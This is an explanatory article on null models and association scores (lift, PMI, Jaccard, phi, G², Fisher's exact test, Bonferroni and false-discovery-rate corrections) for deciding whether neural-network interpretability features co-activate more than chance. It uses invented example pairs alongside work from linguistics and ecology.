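# Null models for co-activation between neural network features

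## Features, firing and overlap by chance

A null model for co-activation estimates how often two features of a neural network would be active together if they were unrelated. Interpretability researchers, who try to explain how these networks work, break a network's activity into thousands or millions of features, each meant to represent one property of the input. They often conclude that two features are related because both are active on the same pieces of text, but some of that overlap would occur by chance. If two unrelated features are each active on a tenth of a text, both will be active together on about a hundredth of it. Researchers need to know the size of this chance overlap before they can interpret the overlap they observe.

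The problem is older than neural networks. Ecologists encountered it when studying species that live on the same islands, and linguists when studying words that often appear side by side.

### From text to features

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. For every token, each layer of the model computes a long list of numbers called activations. Each layer adds its output to a running total called the residual stream, which becomes the next layer's input. Earlier words affect the activations, so those for "bank" after "river" differ from those after "savings".

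A single neuron's activation is hard to interpret because the neuron tends to respond to many unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is a pattern across many neurons.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that researchers train to undo the mixing. Its first half, the encoder, turns the list of activations x into a much longer list of feature activations f₁, f₂, … f_m, nearly all of them zero. Its second half, the decoder, tries to rebuild x as a weighted sum:

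x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_m d_m

Here b is a constant and dᵢ is a fixed direction for feature i. Training reduces the squared error between x and x̂ while keeping few features active, either by penalizing the sum of the f's or by keeping the K largest and setting the rest to zero. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) explain in *Position* that few features should be active because a single sentence contains only a few of the many concepts in a dataset. One of their examples is a feature for the Byzantine Empire, which is active on an English sentence about the Blues and Greens in Constantinople and on French and Spanish phrases about the eastern empire.

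A feature (some papers call it a latent) is one unit of this learned dictionary. It fires on a token when its activation on that token is above zero, or above some small threshold.

A transcoder is built like an SAE, but instead of reproducing its own input, it takes the input of one part of the model and reproduces that part's output. It therefore stands in for a step of the model's computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) applies transcoders to the multilayer perceptron (MLP), the part of each layer that processes every token separately. One of the paper's transcoder features, in the small model GPT-2, responds most to the tokens "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", and so apparently to Polish and similar surnames. Transcoders also make connections between features easier to study, because the effect of an earlier feature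 on a later one is the earlier feature's activation times a fixed number, the virtual weight, which depends only on the trained weights. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) distinguishes these per-layer transcoders from cross-layer transcoders, whose features help to predict the outputs of all later MLPs.

These dictionaries are large, and only a tiny fraction of their features fire on any one token. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) describes a cross-layer transcoder with 10 million features, trained on an 18-layer model, in which 88 features were active on an average token. A token with 88 active features still contains 88 × 87 / 2 = 3,828 pairs of features that fire together, and most of those pairs presumably have no special relation.

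### The firing table

To study overlap, researchers often ignore how strongly a feature activates and record only whether it fires. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) defines an indicator that equals 1 if a feature's activation in a given context exceeds a threshold and 0 otherwise. Arranged with a row per feature and a column per token, these indicators form a firing table. Here is one for five invented features and an invented text of ten tokens, "The bank raised rates. The river bank flooded."

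| Feature | The | bank | raised | rates | . | The | river | bank | flooded | . | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the word "bank" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| money | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| water | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| past-tense verb | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| inside a sentence | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 8 |
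| Token total | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 18 |

A feature's firing rate is its row total divided by the number of tokens. The "money" feature has a firing rate of 30%. A column's sum is the token total, the number of features active on that token.

"Money" and "inside a sentence" fire together on three tokens, as many as any pair in the table. But "inside a sentence" fires on eight of the ten tokens, so it was almost bound to overlap with "money" by chance. "Money" and the word "bank" fire together on only one token, though most readers would consider that pair more closely related.

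### Four cells and an expected count

The rows for two features A and B in a firing table can be summarized by four counts. Let N be the number of tokens, n_A and n_B the numbers of tokens on which A and B fire, and n_AB the number on which both fire.

| | B fires | B silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fires | n_AB | n_A − n_AB | n_A |
| A silent | n_B − n_AB | N − n_A − n_B + n_AB | N − n_A |
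| Total | n_B | N − n_B | N |

Given the totals, n_AB determines the other three cells. Reducing the data to these counts discards the order of the tokens, the documents they came from, and all the other features that were active at the time.

How large would n_AB be if A and B had nothing to do with each other? Leave A's firings where they are and drop B's n_B firings on tokens picked blindly, no token twice. Any given token then has a chance of n_B / N of receiving one. A fires on n_A tokens, so on average the number that carry both is

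expected count = n_A × n_B / N

The same result follows more directly from the definition of independence. If two features fire independently, the probability that both fire on a given token is (n_A / N) × (n_B / N), so the expected number of tokens on which both fire, among N tokens, is n_A × n_B / N. The expected count in each of the other three cells is also its row total times its column total, divided by N. *Collocations (part 2)*, by Baroni and Evert, gives these formulas for pairs of words.

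In the ten-token text, the expected overlap between "money" and "inside a sentence" is 3 × 8 / 10 = 2.4, and the observed overlap of 3 is a quarter higher. For "money" and "bank", the expected overlap is 0.6, and the observed overlap of 1 is two thirds higher. "Money" and "bank" therefore rank second by raw overlap but first by overlap relative to chance, although ten tokens are too few to prove anything.

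The same thing happens in real text. *Unit 4* of Baroni and Evert's statistics course for linguists (2010) gives the example of the word pair "is to", which occurs 260 times in the Brown corpus, a collection of about a million words of American English. Words in random order would produce the pair about as often, because "is" occurs about 10,000 times and "to" about 26,000 times, and 10,000 × 26,000 / 1,000,000 = 260. The count alone therefore doesn't show that "is to" is a fixed expression.

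### Three pairs

Three invented pairs of features, all from a text of N = 1,000,000 tokens, show how much the raw count and the comparison with chance can differ.

| Pair | A fires | B fires | Both fire | Expected | Observed / expected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, common | 100,000 | 50,000 | 6,000 | 5,000 | 1.2 |
| 2, rare | 100 | 100 | 5 | 0.01 | 500 |
| 3, very rare | 20 | 20 | 1 | 0.0004 | 2,500 |

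Ranking pairs by shared tokens puts pair 1 first, with 6,000 against 5 for pair 2 and 1 for pair 3. But 5,000 of those 6,000 would be expected if its two features were unrelated, and the excess is only a fifth of the expected count. Pair 2 shares five tokens, where 0.01 would be expected by chance. The last column, usually called lift (its logarithm is pointwise mutual information), reverses the ranking, but this raises a different concern because pair 3 now comes first on the basis of a single token.

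Using a percentage does not solve the problem. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* also defines a co-activation rate, which is essentially the share of one feature's firings on which a second feature fires too. With A as the first feature, the rate is 6% for pair 1 and 5% for pairs 2 and 3, so the three pairs look similar. But B fires on 5% of all tokens in pair 1, 0.01% in pair 2 and 0.002% in pair 3.

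Firing rates often differ this much. In *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) report that a substantial fraction of SAE features fire on 10% to 50% of tokens. These features seem to reflect something in the model itself rather than noise, because far fewer of them appeared when the researchers removed the directions they occupy from the model's activations and trained a new SAE on the remainder.

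*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) uses a feature that fires on about 0.01% of tokens, the rate in pair 2, to illustrate a problem in testing rare features. The features in pair 3 would fire about twice in 100,000 tokens. *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents a large set of SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B, treats it as satisfactory if around 10% of features never fire in a sample of 100,000 tokens.

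Firing rates fall off steeply between the extremes. *Adaptive Sparse Allocation with Mutual Choice & Feature Choice Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) fits them closely with a Zipf curve, in which a few items are very common and most are rare, as with word frequencies. In most pairs, therefore, both features are rare. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counted the tokens on which features in neighbouring layers fired together, and treated pairs with ten or fewer as never co-firing. Pairs 2 and 3 would both fall within that limit. For one pair of layers, at least 96% of feature pairs fell within it with 2 million tokens of text, and 86% still did with 10 million.

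### What stays fixed

The formula n_A × n_B / N comes from a very simple null model. A null model is a procedure that generates data without the relation under test while keeping chosen properties of the real data. Here, the procedure places B's firings on tokens at random, which keeps the number of tokens and each feature's firing count but preserves nothing else. A more complicated procedure may have no formula, in which case a researcher generates many random tables, counts the overlap in each, and sees where the real count falls among them.

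The choice of which properties to keep can change the result even when the data stay the same. Suppose a dictionary has 10,000 features, of which 100 are active on each token, and a researcher keeps only the total number of firings and scatters them evenly over the whole table. In the shuffled table, every feature fires on about 1% of tokens, or 10,000 in a million, and every pair has an expected overlap of 100. Pair 1, with its 6,000 shared tokens, comes out at sixty times chance. Pair 2 comes out at a twentieth of chance, as if its two features tended not to fire together.

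That null model treats all features as equally common, which seems unrealistic, but ecologists have used its counterpart. Their data also form a table of zeros and ones, with a row per species and a column per site. They test whether the table is nested, meaning that the species at sites with few species are a subset of those at sites with many. Gotelli and Ulrich (2012), in *Statistical challenges in null model analysis*, report that most real tables look significantly nested against a null model that treats all species and all sites alike, but only about 10% do against one that keeps the row and column totals. According to a note from the Norwegian Computing Center, there are at least nine null models for such tables, which differ in how they treat those totals.

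A null model can also hold more fixed than the firing rates. Suppose both features of pair 1 fire mostly in program code. If the null model keeps each feature's firings within the same kind of text, the expected number of shared tokens rises above 5,000, and some or all of the excess may disappear. A null model that holds everything fixed reproduces the original table and can't test anything. A claim that two features fire together "more often than chance" is therefore incomplete until the researcher specifies what the null model held fixed.

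A good deal of interpretability work depends on how chance overlap is defined. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Neill, Wu and colleagues, 2024) uses co-firing to find feature families, in which a broad feature that fires often sits above several narrower ones. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores each pair of features by how far the four cells of its contingency table depart from independence. It then links the top one percent of pairs and obtains 814 clusters, which serve as fixed units in the later analysis. Because the cutoff is a fixed percentage, the method would link one percent of pairs even in shuffled data. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (2026), a study of models trained on single-cell data, instead keeps a link only if its score passes a threshold set at p < 0.001 under random permutation.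 This guards better against accidental links, though how well depends on what the permutations preserved.

Claims about circuits, the chains of features through which a model arrives at an output, can also depend on co-firing. Ameisen and colleagues found that many large virtual weights join features with no sensible relation, so they multiplied each weight by a measure of how active the source feature is when the target feature fires. Many more of the top connections then made sense. But they also point out that some extremely small weights received strong scores, which means those scores came largely from the co-firing statistics. If source and target are independent, the multiplier equals the source's average activation, so a source that is active nearly everywhere gets a large multiplier for every target, even unrelated ones.

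## Lift, pointwise mutual information and other scores

Once researchers have the observed and expected counts for a pair of features, they have to choose among many scores. Most of these come from work on shopping baskets, words or species, and some of the most popular do not use the expected count. The scores below need only n_AB, n_A, n_B and, in most cases, N.

### Conditional probability and lift

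The simplest score is the one-way conditional probability, essentially the co-activation rate from the work on steering side effects:

P(B | A) = n_AB / n_A

Conditional probability depends on which feature is conditioned on. For pair 1, P(B | A) is 6% but P(A | B) is 12%. If the two features are independent, P(B | A) equals B's firing rate, so a common B gets a high score even with every feature it is independent of.

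People who mine sales records for buying habits had the same difficulty. Their usual method kept a rule such as "people who buy tea also buy coffee" if enough baskets contained both items and if enough of the tea baskets also contained coffee. The second condition, which they call confidence, is a conditional probability. Brin, Motwani and Silverstein (1997), in *Beyond Market Baskets*, give the example of a shop where 25% of customers buy tea, 90% buy coffee and 20% buy both. The confidence is 20/25, or 80%, which looks high. But 90% of all customers buy coffee, so tea drinkers are less likely than the average customer to buy it. Dividing the observed count by the expected count brings this out:

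lift = observed / expected = N × n_AB / (n_A × n_B)

For tea and coffee, lift is 0.20 / (0.25 × 0.90) = 0.89. A value of 1 means independence, and a value below 1 means the two items occur together less often than they would if they were independent. Brin and colleagues called this quantity "interest". Hahsler, in *A Comparison of Commonly Used Interest Measures for Association Rules*, lists it as lift and credits it to another 1997 paper that Brin co-wrote.

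Lift equals P(B | A) divided by B's firing rate, and swapping A and B doesn't change it. Its baseline is the simple null model used to calculate the expected count, in which A and B fire independently.

The maximum possible lift varies from pair to pair. Two features can't share more tokens than the rarer one fires on, so lift can't exceed N divided by the larger of the two firing counts. That maximum is 10 for pair 1, 10,000 for pair 2 and 50,000 for pair 3. Keeping only pairs with a lift above 10 therefore excludes every pair that includes a feature firing on a tenth of the tokens, however closely the two features are related.

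### Pointwise mutual information

Pointwise mutual information (PMI) is the logarithm of lift, usually to base 2:

PMI(A, B) = log₂ [ P(A, B) / (P(A) × P(B)) ]

The unit is the bit, and each extra bit doubles the lift. Independence gives 0.

*Word Association Norms, Mutual Information, and Lexicography* (Church and Hanks, 1990) proposed PMI as an inexpensive way to measure which words go together. Psychologists had measured this by asking thousands of people to write down the word that a given word brought to mind. Church and Hanks instead counted how often one word followed another within a window of five words. In 15 million words of newswire from 1987, "a" preceded "doctors" 41 times and "doctors" preceded "nurses" 30 times. PMI reverses the order, giving "doctors … nurses" 10.7 bits, or about 1,700 times the rate expected by chance, and "a … doctors" 0.95 bits.

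Even the score of 0.95 for "a … doctors" is too high, because a five-word window gives the second word four places to appear, so chance alone produces about four times as many pairs as the formula assumes. Church and Hanks point out that correcting for this subtracts 2 bits from every score. The score for "a … doctors" then falls to about −1, which means the pair occurs about half as often as expected by chance. The same correction matters for features if a researcher counts co-firing within a sentence but computes the expected count from single tokens.

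As a very rough rule, Church and Hanks found that word pairs with pointwise mutual information above 3 bits tended to be interesting. I would not apply that threshold to features, because 3 bits is a lift of 8, which no pair can reach if either feature fires on more than an eighth of the tokens.

Negative scores are hard to interpret for rare items. The features in pair 2 have an expected overlap of 0.01 tokens, so finding no overlap at all would tell a researcher nothing. The text would have to be 500 times longer, at 500 million tokens, before the expected overlap reached 5 and its absence became informative. For this reason many linguists use positive PMI, which replaces every negative score with zero:

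PPMI = max(PMI, 0)

Positive PMI (PPMI) replaces negative PMI scores with zero. Jurafsky and Martin explain in the textbook appendix *Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI)* that this handles pairs that never occur together, whose PMI would be minus infinity. But it discards well-supported negative scores along with noisy ones. In their small table of counts from Wikipedia, "cherry" and "computer" occur together twice, although the row and column totals imply about 207 times if the words were independent. The PMI is −6.7, but the PPMI is 0, the same as for two unrelated words. Anyone looking for features that exclude each other therefore needs the negative scores.

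### Jaccard, Dice and overlap

Ecologists often measure how far two species share the same sites without asking how much sharing chance would produce. Warrens (2008), in *On association coefficients for 2X2 tables*, reviews their scores. For features, three common ones are:

Jaccard = n_AB / (n_A + n_B − n_AB)

Dice = 2 × n_AB / (n_A + n_B)

overlap = n_AB / min(n_A, n_B)

The Jaccard index is the number of tokens on which both features fire divided by the number on which at least one fires. The Dice coefficient is similar but counts the shared tokens twice. The overlap coefficient is the larger of the two conditional probabilities that one feature fires given that the other does, so it equals 1 whenever one feature fires only where the other does.

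None of the three scores uses the tokens on which both features are silent. Ecologists leave out joint absences because two species aren't alike just for being missing from the same places. The same reasoning applies to firing tables, where nearly every cell is zero. A score that counted joint silence as agreement would make any two rare features look almost identical. The two features in pair 3, for example, fire together only once, but on 99.996% of tokens they either both fire or both stay silent.

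Jaccard leaves out the silent tokens, so it doesn't use N and can't compare the overlap with an expected count. Take two unrelated features that each fire on 10% of tokens. Both fire on 1% of tokens and at least one fires on 19%, so their Jaccard score is about 0.053, higher than that of any of the three example pairs. If each fires on half the tokens, the score reaches 0.33 by chance. Warrens notes that a zero value under independence isn't particularly important for scores of this kind, because ecologists use them to measure how often species occur together. Researchers who read a high Jaccard score as a sign of more overlap than chance predicts are using it for a different purpose.

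Jaccard is still a reasonable tool for finding near-duplicate features, because two unrelated features would score 0.9 only if each fired on about 95% of tokens. Unlike lift, it is also unaffected by tokens on which neither feature fires. Adding a million such tokens for pair 1 doubles its lift from 1.2 to 2.4, although the features have not changed, and leaves its Jaccard score at 0.042.

### Phi and its upper bound

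The phi coefficient is the ordinary correlation coefficient applied to two rows of zeros and ones:

φ = (N × n_AB − n_A × n_B) / √[ n_A × n_B × (N − n_A) × (N − n_B) ]

It uses all four cells of the table and equals 0 under independence, so it avoids the problem with Jaccard. It looks as if it should run from −1 to 1, like any correlation. But φ = 1 requires the two features to fire on exactly the same tokens, which is impossible if one fires more often than the other. Warrens gives the largest value that the firing rates allow. If p_A is the lower firing rate and p_B the higher, it simplifies to:

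φ_max = √[ p_A × (1 − p_B) / (p_B × (1 − p_A)) ]

For pair 1 the maximum is 0.69. The maximum is much lower when one feature is much more common than the other. Suppose a broad feature fires on 10% of tokens and a narrow one on 0.1%, and the narrow one never fires without the broad one. Then φ is only √(0.001 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 0.999)) = 0.095. Two narrow features that each fire on 0.1% of tokens and share a tenth of their firings would score slightly higher, at 0.099. This is a serious drawback when looking for feature families with a broad feature above several narrow ones.

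Some statisticians therefore divide φ by its maximum. Warrens shows that the result is an older coefficient, Loevinger's H:

H = (n_AB − expected) / (min(n_A, n_B) − expected)

The perfectly nested pair now scores 1. But a feature that fires only once in the text also scores 1 if the broad feature is active on that token. If the broad feature fires on 10% of tokens, this would happen by chance one time in ten.

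### Dunning's likelihood ratio

The scores so far describe how large an overlap is. Statisticians also want to know whether it could be an accident, and the traditional tool is the chi-squared statistic. With O for the observed count in a cell and E for the expected count, it is:

χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E

The sum runs over the four cells. For a 2×2 table, χ² equals N × φ². If the features are independent and the expected counts are large enough, χ² is below 3.84 in 95% of samples.

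The condition about expected counts is the difficulty. Brin and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that every cell should have an expected count above 1 and at least 80% of cells should have one above 5. In a four-cell table, this means all four expected counts must be above 5. Two equally common features in a million tokens would each have to fire more than about 2,200 times to meet this rule, and pairs 2 and 3 fall far short of it.

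Dunning (1993), in *Accurate Methods for the Statistics of Surprise and Coincidence*, argued that chi-squared is unsuitable for most work on text because it relies on the normal distribution, which poorly describes counts that are nearly always zero. Words that occur less than once in 50,000 words make up 20% to 30% of typical English newswire and include most of the technical vocabulary. Dunning gives the example of a word expected 0.1 times in a sample of 100 words. The true probability of seeing it at least once is 0.095, but the normal approximation gives 0.0022, which is about 40 times too low. For a word expected 0.01 times, the approximation is too low by a factor of more than 10²⁰, so no fixed correction can work for both words.

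Dunning's alternative compares two explanations of the data. In one, B fires at the same rate whether or not A is active. In the other, B has one rate when A fires and a different rate when A is silent. For pair 1 the single rate is 5%, and the separate rates are 6% and 4.9%. Each explanation assigns a probability to the observed counts, and twice the natural logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities is the statistic now usually written G². In terms of the four cells it is:

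G² = 2 × Σ O × ln(O / E)

A cell with O = 0 adds nothing to G². For pair 3, the counts are nearly a thousand times more probable with two rates than with one, which gives a G² of 14. For pair 2, the ratio is about 270 billion and G² is 53. Two rates can never fit worse than one, because they are fitted to the data, so a small G² is little evidence that the rates differ. G² and χ² are nearly the same when the counts are large, but can differ enormously when they are small.

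To compare G² and chi-squared on real text, Dunning took 31,777 words from the Union Bank of Switzerland, mostly about market conditions, and ranked pairs of adjacent words by each statistic. G² ranked "the swiss", "can be", "previous year" and "mineral water" highest. Chi-squared ranked "natel c" first, a pair that occurred three times, followed by a long run of pairs that occurred once. Each pair in that run scored 31,777, because chi-squared equals the length of the text when two words occur only together. "Mineral water", which occurred ten times, ranked below all of them. Of the 2,693 pairs in the analysis, only 11 met the conditions for chi-squared, and all 11 contained the word "the".

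Some of those single occurrences, such as "wood pulp" and "window frames", are good English phrases, while others, such as "instance 280" and "maturity hovered", are accidents. Chi-squared gives them all the same score because one occurrence isn't enough to tell them apart. G² also gives them all the same score, but it is only about 23, compared with 167 for "mineral water".

This evidence is fairly informal. Dunning judged the rankings by how natural the word pairs looked, and compared them with rankings by chi-squared, not PMI, though the paper mentions that PMI is overestimated when counts are small. Moore (2004), in *On Log-Likelihood-Ratios and the Significance of Rare Events*, reports that the use of G² was still controversial a decade later, and compares G² with an exact test.

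### Why lift and G² disagree

The table gives every score for the three example pairs. The second column shows what an unrelated pair would score.

| Score | If unrelated | Pair 1, common | Pair 2, rare | Pair 3, very rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared tokens | n_A × n_B / N | 6,000 | 5 | 1 |
| P(B given A) | B's firing rate | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Lift | 1 | 1.2 | 500 | 2,500 |
| PMI and PPMI, in bits | 0 for PMI | 0.26 | 8.97 | 11.29 |
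| Jaccard | depends on firing rates | 0.042 | 0.026 | 0.026 |
| Dice | depends on firing rates | 0.080 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Overlap | the higher firing rate | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Phi | 0 | 0.015 | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| χ² | usually below 3.84 | 234 | 2,490 | 2,498 |
| G² | usually below 3.84 | 222 | 53 | 14 |

Lift and G² rank the pairs in exactly opposite orders. Lift is a ratio, so it takes no account of how many tokens lie behind it. G² depends on both the ratio and the number of tokens. When both features are rare, it is approximately:

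G² ≈ 2 × [ n_AB × ln(lift) − (n_AB − expected) ]

The logarithm of the lift is ln(2,500) = 7.8 for pair 3 and only 0.18 for pair 1, but it is multiplied by the number of shared tokens, which is 1 for pair 3 and 6,000 for pair 1. Taking the logarithm reduces the ratio between the two lifts from about 2,000 to about 43. The shared token counts differ by a factor of 6,000, so they determine the ranking.

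The two scores can agree. If the features in pair 2 shared 50 of their 100 firings instead of 5, lift would be 5,000 and G² about 813, and the pair would rank first on both.

Chi-squared agrees with lift here, which is an example of Dunning's complaint. Nearly all of pair 3's chi-squared score of 2,498 comes from a single cell with an observed count of 1 and an expected count of 0.0004, because the squared difference between the two counts is divided by the expected count.

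### Correcting PMI for rare events

PMI tends to be higher for rare events for two reasons. First, pairs 2 and 3 both share 5% of their firings, but the features in pair 3 are a fifth as common, so the same percentage overlap gives five times the lift. That difference is legitimate, because sharing 5% of firings is more remarkable for rarer features. Second, sampling noise has a large effect on lift when few tokens are shared. If the features in pair 3 had not fired together on their one shared token, their lift would have been 0, and with one more shared token it would have been 5,000. The top of a list sorted by PMI therefore tends to contain the rare pairs whose overlap was most inflated by chance.

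Linguists have tried several remedies, the crudest of which is a minimum count. Church and Hanks ignored all pairs that occurred five times or fewer, which they called a "simple but arbitrary threshold". They would have preferred to drop pairs that failed a significance test, but estimating the variance it required was beyond the scope of their paper. Their threshold would remove pairs 2 and 3 and keep only pair 1, which has the lowest lift of the three. Hahsler describes this as the rare item problem, in which a minimum count discards infrequent items that could still yield valuable rules. In an SAE dictionary the loss can be very large, as with the minimum of ten shared tokens in the study of neighbouring layers.

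A gentler approach is to discount scores that rest on small counts. Mohammad and Hirst give a general form of one such discount, which multiplies PMI by m / (m + 1), where m is the smaller of the two items' counts. This barely changes the scores of the example pairs. Pair 3 falls from 11.29 to 10.75 and pair 2 from 8.97 to 8.88, because 20 firings already bring the factor close to 1. Pair 3's weakness is that it has only one shared token, so a factor of n_AB / (n_AB + 1) would be more suitable. It would halve pair 3's score to 5.6 and reduce pair 2's only to 7.5.

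Jurafsky and Martin describe two other corrections. One raises the counts of context words to the power 0.75 before turning them into probabilities, which makes rare contexts look more common than they are. Applied to feature B, this would cut pair 3's advantage over pair 2 from a factor of 5 to about 3.3. It would also make the score depend on which feature comes first. The other correction adds a constant, typically between 0.1 and 3, to every count in the table of words and contexts.

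A simple way to apply the second idea to a pair of features is to add 1 to both the observed and the expected count before dividing. The three lifts then become 1.2, 5.9 and 2.0. This ranking seems sensible, since it puts the rare but repeated overlap first. But the 5.9 no longer estimates how far pair 2 exceeds chance, and its value depends on the constant added.

Normalising is a third option. Gerlof Bouma proposed normalised PMI in 2009:

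NPMI = PMI / −log₂ P(A, B)

The denominator is the PMI that the pair would have if its two features always fired together. NPMI therefore runs from −1, for features that never fire together, through 0 for independence to 1 for features that always fire together. This puts common and rare pairs on the same scale, unlike plain PMI, but it does not remove the noise in scores based on few shared tokens. The three pairs score 0.036, 0.51 and 0.57, so the pair with one shared token still ranks first.

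A variant squares P(A, B) inside the logarithm. It ranks pair 1 first and ties pairs 2 and 3, but independent features no longer score zero.

Damani (2013), in *Improving Pointwise Mutual Information (PMI) by Incorporating Significant Co-occurrence*, builds the amount of evidence into the score. In place of the expected count, the formula uses a higher count that chance would exceed with at most a chosen probability δ:

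n_A × n_B / N + √( n_A × ln(1/δ) / 2 )

With δ = 0.05, this count is about 12.3 for pair 2, compared with five shared tokens observed, so the corrected PMI is negative. Yet the probability that two independent features with these firing rates would share five or more tokens is less than one in a trillion. The formula uses a bound that holds for any firing rate but is extremely loose for rare features, so the correction filters out pair 2 along with pair 3.

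These corrections helped linguists. Damani reports that the corrected measure outperformed other co-occurrence measures on many public datasets, and the power of 0.75 improved word embeddings, which represent words as lists of numbers, on a wide range of tasks. Recchia and Nulty (2017), in *Improving a Fundamental Measure of Lexical Association*, found that PMI outperformed word embeddings with default settings once they gave less weight to rare words and changed how they counted co-occurrences. But a correction that improves performance on language tasks may not suit deciding whether two features overlap by chance, so it would need testing on features first.

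### Strength and evidence

Much of the disagreement between scores comes from confusing the strength of an association with the evidence for it. Strength is how far the overlap departs from the baseline, and lift, PMI and phi all measure it in some form. χ² and G² are meant to measure evidence, which is how hard it would be to explain the overlap as an accident. If ten times as much text were collected and every count grew tenfold, lift would stay the same and G² would be ten times larger. Pair 3 would then have ten shared tokens, a lift of 2,500 as before, and a G² of about 137 instead of 14.

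Šuster (2011) illustrates the difference with the word "dangerous". The pair "dangerous and" is very frequent and highly significant, but it occurs only slightly more often than expected. "Dangerous driving" is also significant, but it occurs much more often than expected. In census data on 30,370 people, Brin and colleagues also found a statistically significant link between being male and being born abroad, although the lift was close to 1. They used chi-squared to decide whether a link existed and lift to describe it.

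That practice seems right for features too, with G² or an exact test in place of chi-squared. But a cutoff of 3.84 would be much too lenient, because a large dictionary contains millions of pairs and many of them would exceed it by chance.

Strong evidence against independence also gives little information about why two features overlap. Dunning acknowledged that neighbouring words are generally not independent, and used G² to rank pairs rather than to test them. With enough text, almost any slight departure from independence produces a large G². At 100 million tokens, pair 1 would have a G² of about 22,000 with its lift still at 1.2, even if the excess overlap arose entirely because both features fire in the same kind of text.

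## Judging millions of feature pairs at once

The p-value of an overlap is the probability that two unrelated features would overlap at least that much. G² only approximates the p-value, and the approximation can fail when the expected overlap is far below one token, as it is for most pairs of features. Fisher's exact test computes the p-value directly.

### Fisher's exact test

The test uses the same random placement of B's firings as the expected count. Write C(n, r) for the number of ways to choose r things from n. B's firings can then land in C(N, n_B) equally likely ways. For exactly j of them to coincide with A, j must fall among the n_A tokens where A fires and the other n_B − j among the rest. The probability of k or more shared tokens is therefore

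P(k or more) = Σ C(n_A, j) × C(N − n_A, n_B − j) / C(N, n_B)

where j runs from k up to the smaller of n_A and n_B.

The p-value is about 0.0004 for pair 3, which has one shared token, and about 7 × 10⁻¹³ for pair 2, which has five. Pair 1 has the smallest p-value, below 10⁻⁴⁵, although its lift is only 1.2.

Pedersen (1996), in *Fishing for Exactness*, recommended Fisher's exact test for word pairs because their counts are so sparse and skewed. The usual objection was that the test took too much computation. Moore found that it took only slightly longer than an approximation based on likelihood ratios, at 67 minutes versus 57 on half a million pairs of English and French sentences. At its worst, the approximation also underestimated the share of accidental word pairs by a factor of about eight.

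Ecologists derived the same calculation in a different way. Veech (2011), in *Beyond randomization*, replaced random shuffles of species among sites with an exact probability, calculated by counting arrangements. Texas State University's *Probabilistic model of species co-occurrence* describes this model as essentially equivalent to Fisher's test. Griffith, Veech and Marsh (2016), in *cooccur*, rewrote it as the formula above and applied it to 13 species of finch on 17 Galápagos islands. *Geospiza fortis* lives on 13 of the islands, and *Geospiza conirostris* lives on two of the other four. If the two islands for *G. conirostris* were chosen at random, the probability that *G. fortis* would be absent from both is 4/17 × 3/16 = 0.044.

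### 134 million pairs

A dictionary of 16,384 features has 16,384 × 16,383 / 2 = 134,209,536 pairs. If every feature fired on 20 tokens in a million and no two were related, each pair would have the same 0.0004 chance of overlapping as pair 3. About 53,700 pairs would then share a token, each with a lift of 2,500 or more. About ten of them would share two tokens and have a lift of 5,000. A researcher who sorted the pairs by lift would see a long list of seemingly strong associations that had all arisen by chance.

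*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its title from a well-known case of this mistake. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis tested many small regions of its brain without correcting for the number of tests, so some regions appeared to respond. The paper reports a similar result for a language model with random weights, in which some components of the activations correlate with the sentiment of film reviews at p < 0.05. A correction for multiple tests should remove those correlations, but it would not remove effects that are too large to be due to chance and also appear in a random network.

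### Bonferroni and the false discovery rate

The Bonferroni correction divides the acceptable risk of error, usually 5%, by the number of tests. For this dictionary the threshold is 0.05 / 134,209,536, or about 3.7 × 10⁻¹⁰. If all the pairs were unrelated, the chance of even one passing would be at most 5%. Pair 2 passes easily, and pair 3 misses by a factor of about a million.

How much overlap a pair needs depends on how often its features fire. The table assumes a million tokens and two equally common features.

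| Each feature fires on | Expected overlap | Shared tokens needed | Lift at that count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 tokens | 0.0004 | 3 | 7,500 |
| 100 tokens | 0.01 | 4 | 400 |
| 1,000 tokens | 1 | 13 | 13 |
| 10,000 tokens | 100 | about 170 | 1.7 |

Bonferroni makes sense when each false result is a serious problem. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses Holm's slightly less strict version on 24,576 tests of single SAE features, because a person then reads every significant feature against its description. Someone mapping a whole dictionary may accept some false links if they make up only a small share of the links reported. The false discovery rate is that share averaged over repeated analyses.

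The false discovery rate is usually controlled with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no larger than its rank times 0.05 / m, and counts every result up to and including that one as significant. If 100,000 pairs qualify, the cutoff is 3.7 × 10⁻⁵, which is 100,000 times looser than Bonferroni. *Generative modeling of intrinsically disordered protein regions by reinforcing sparse autoencoder features* (2026) applies the procedure to 16,384 features of a protein model, with the same null distribution as Fisher's test. But it tests each feature against a label, so it runs thousands of tests rather than millions.

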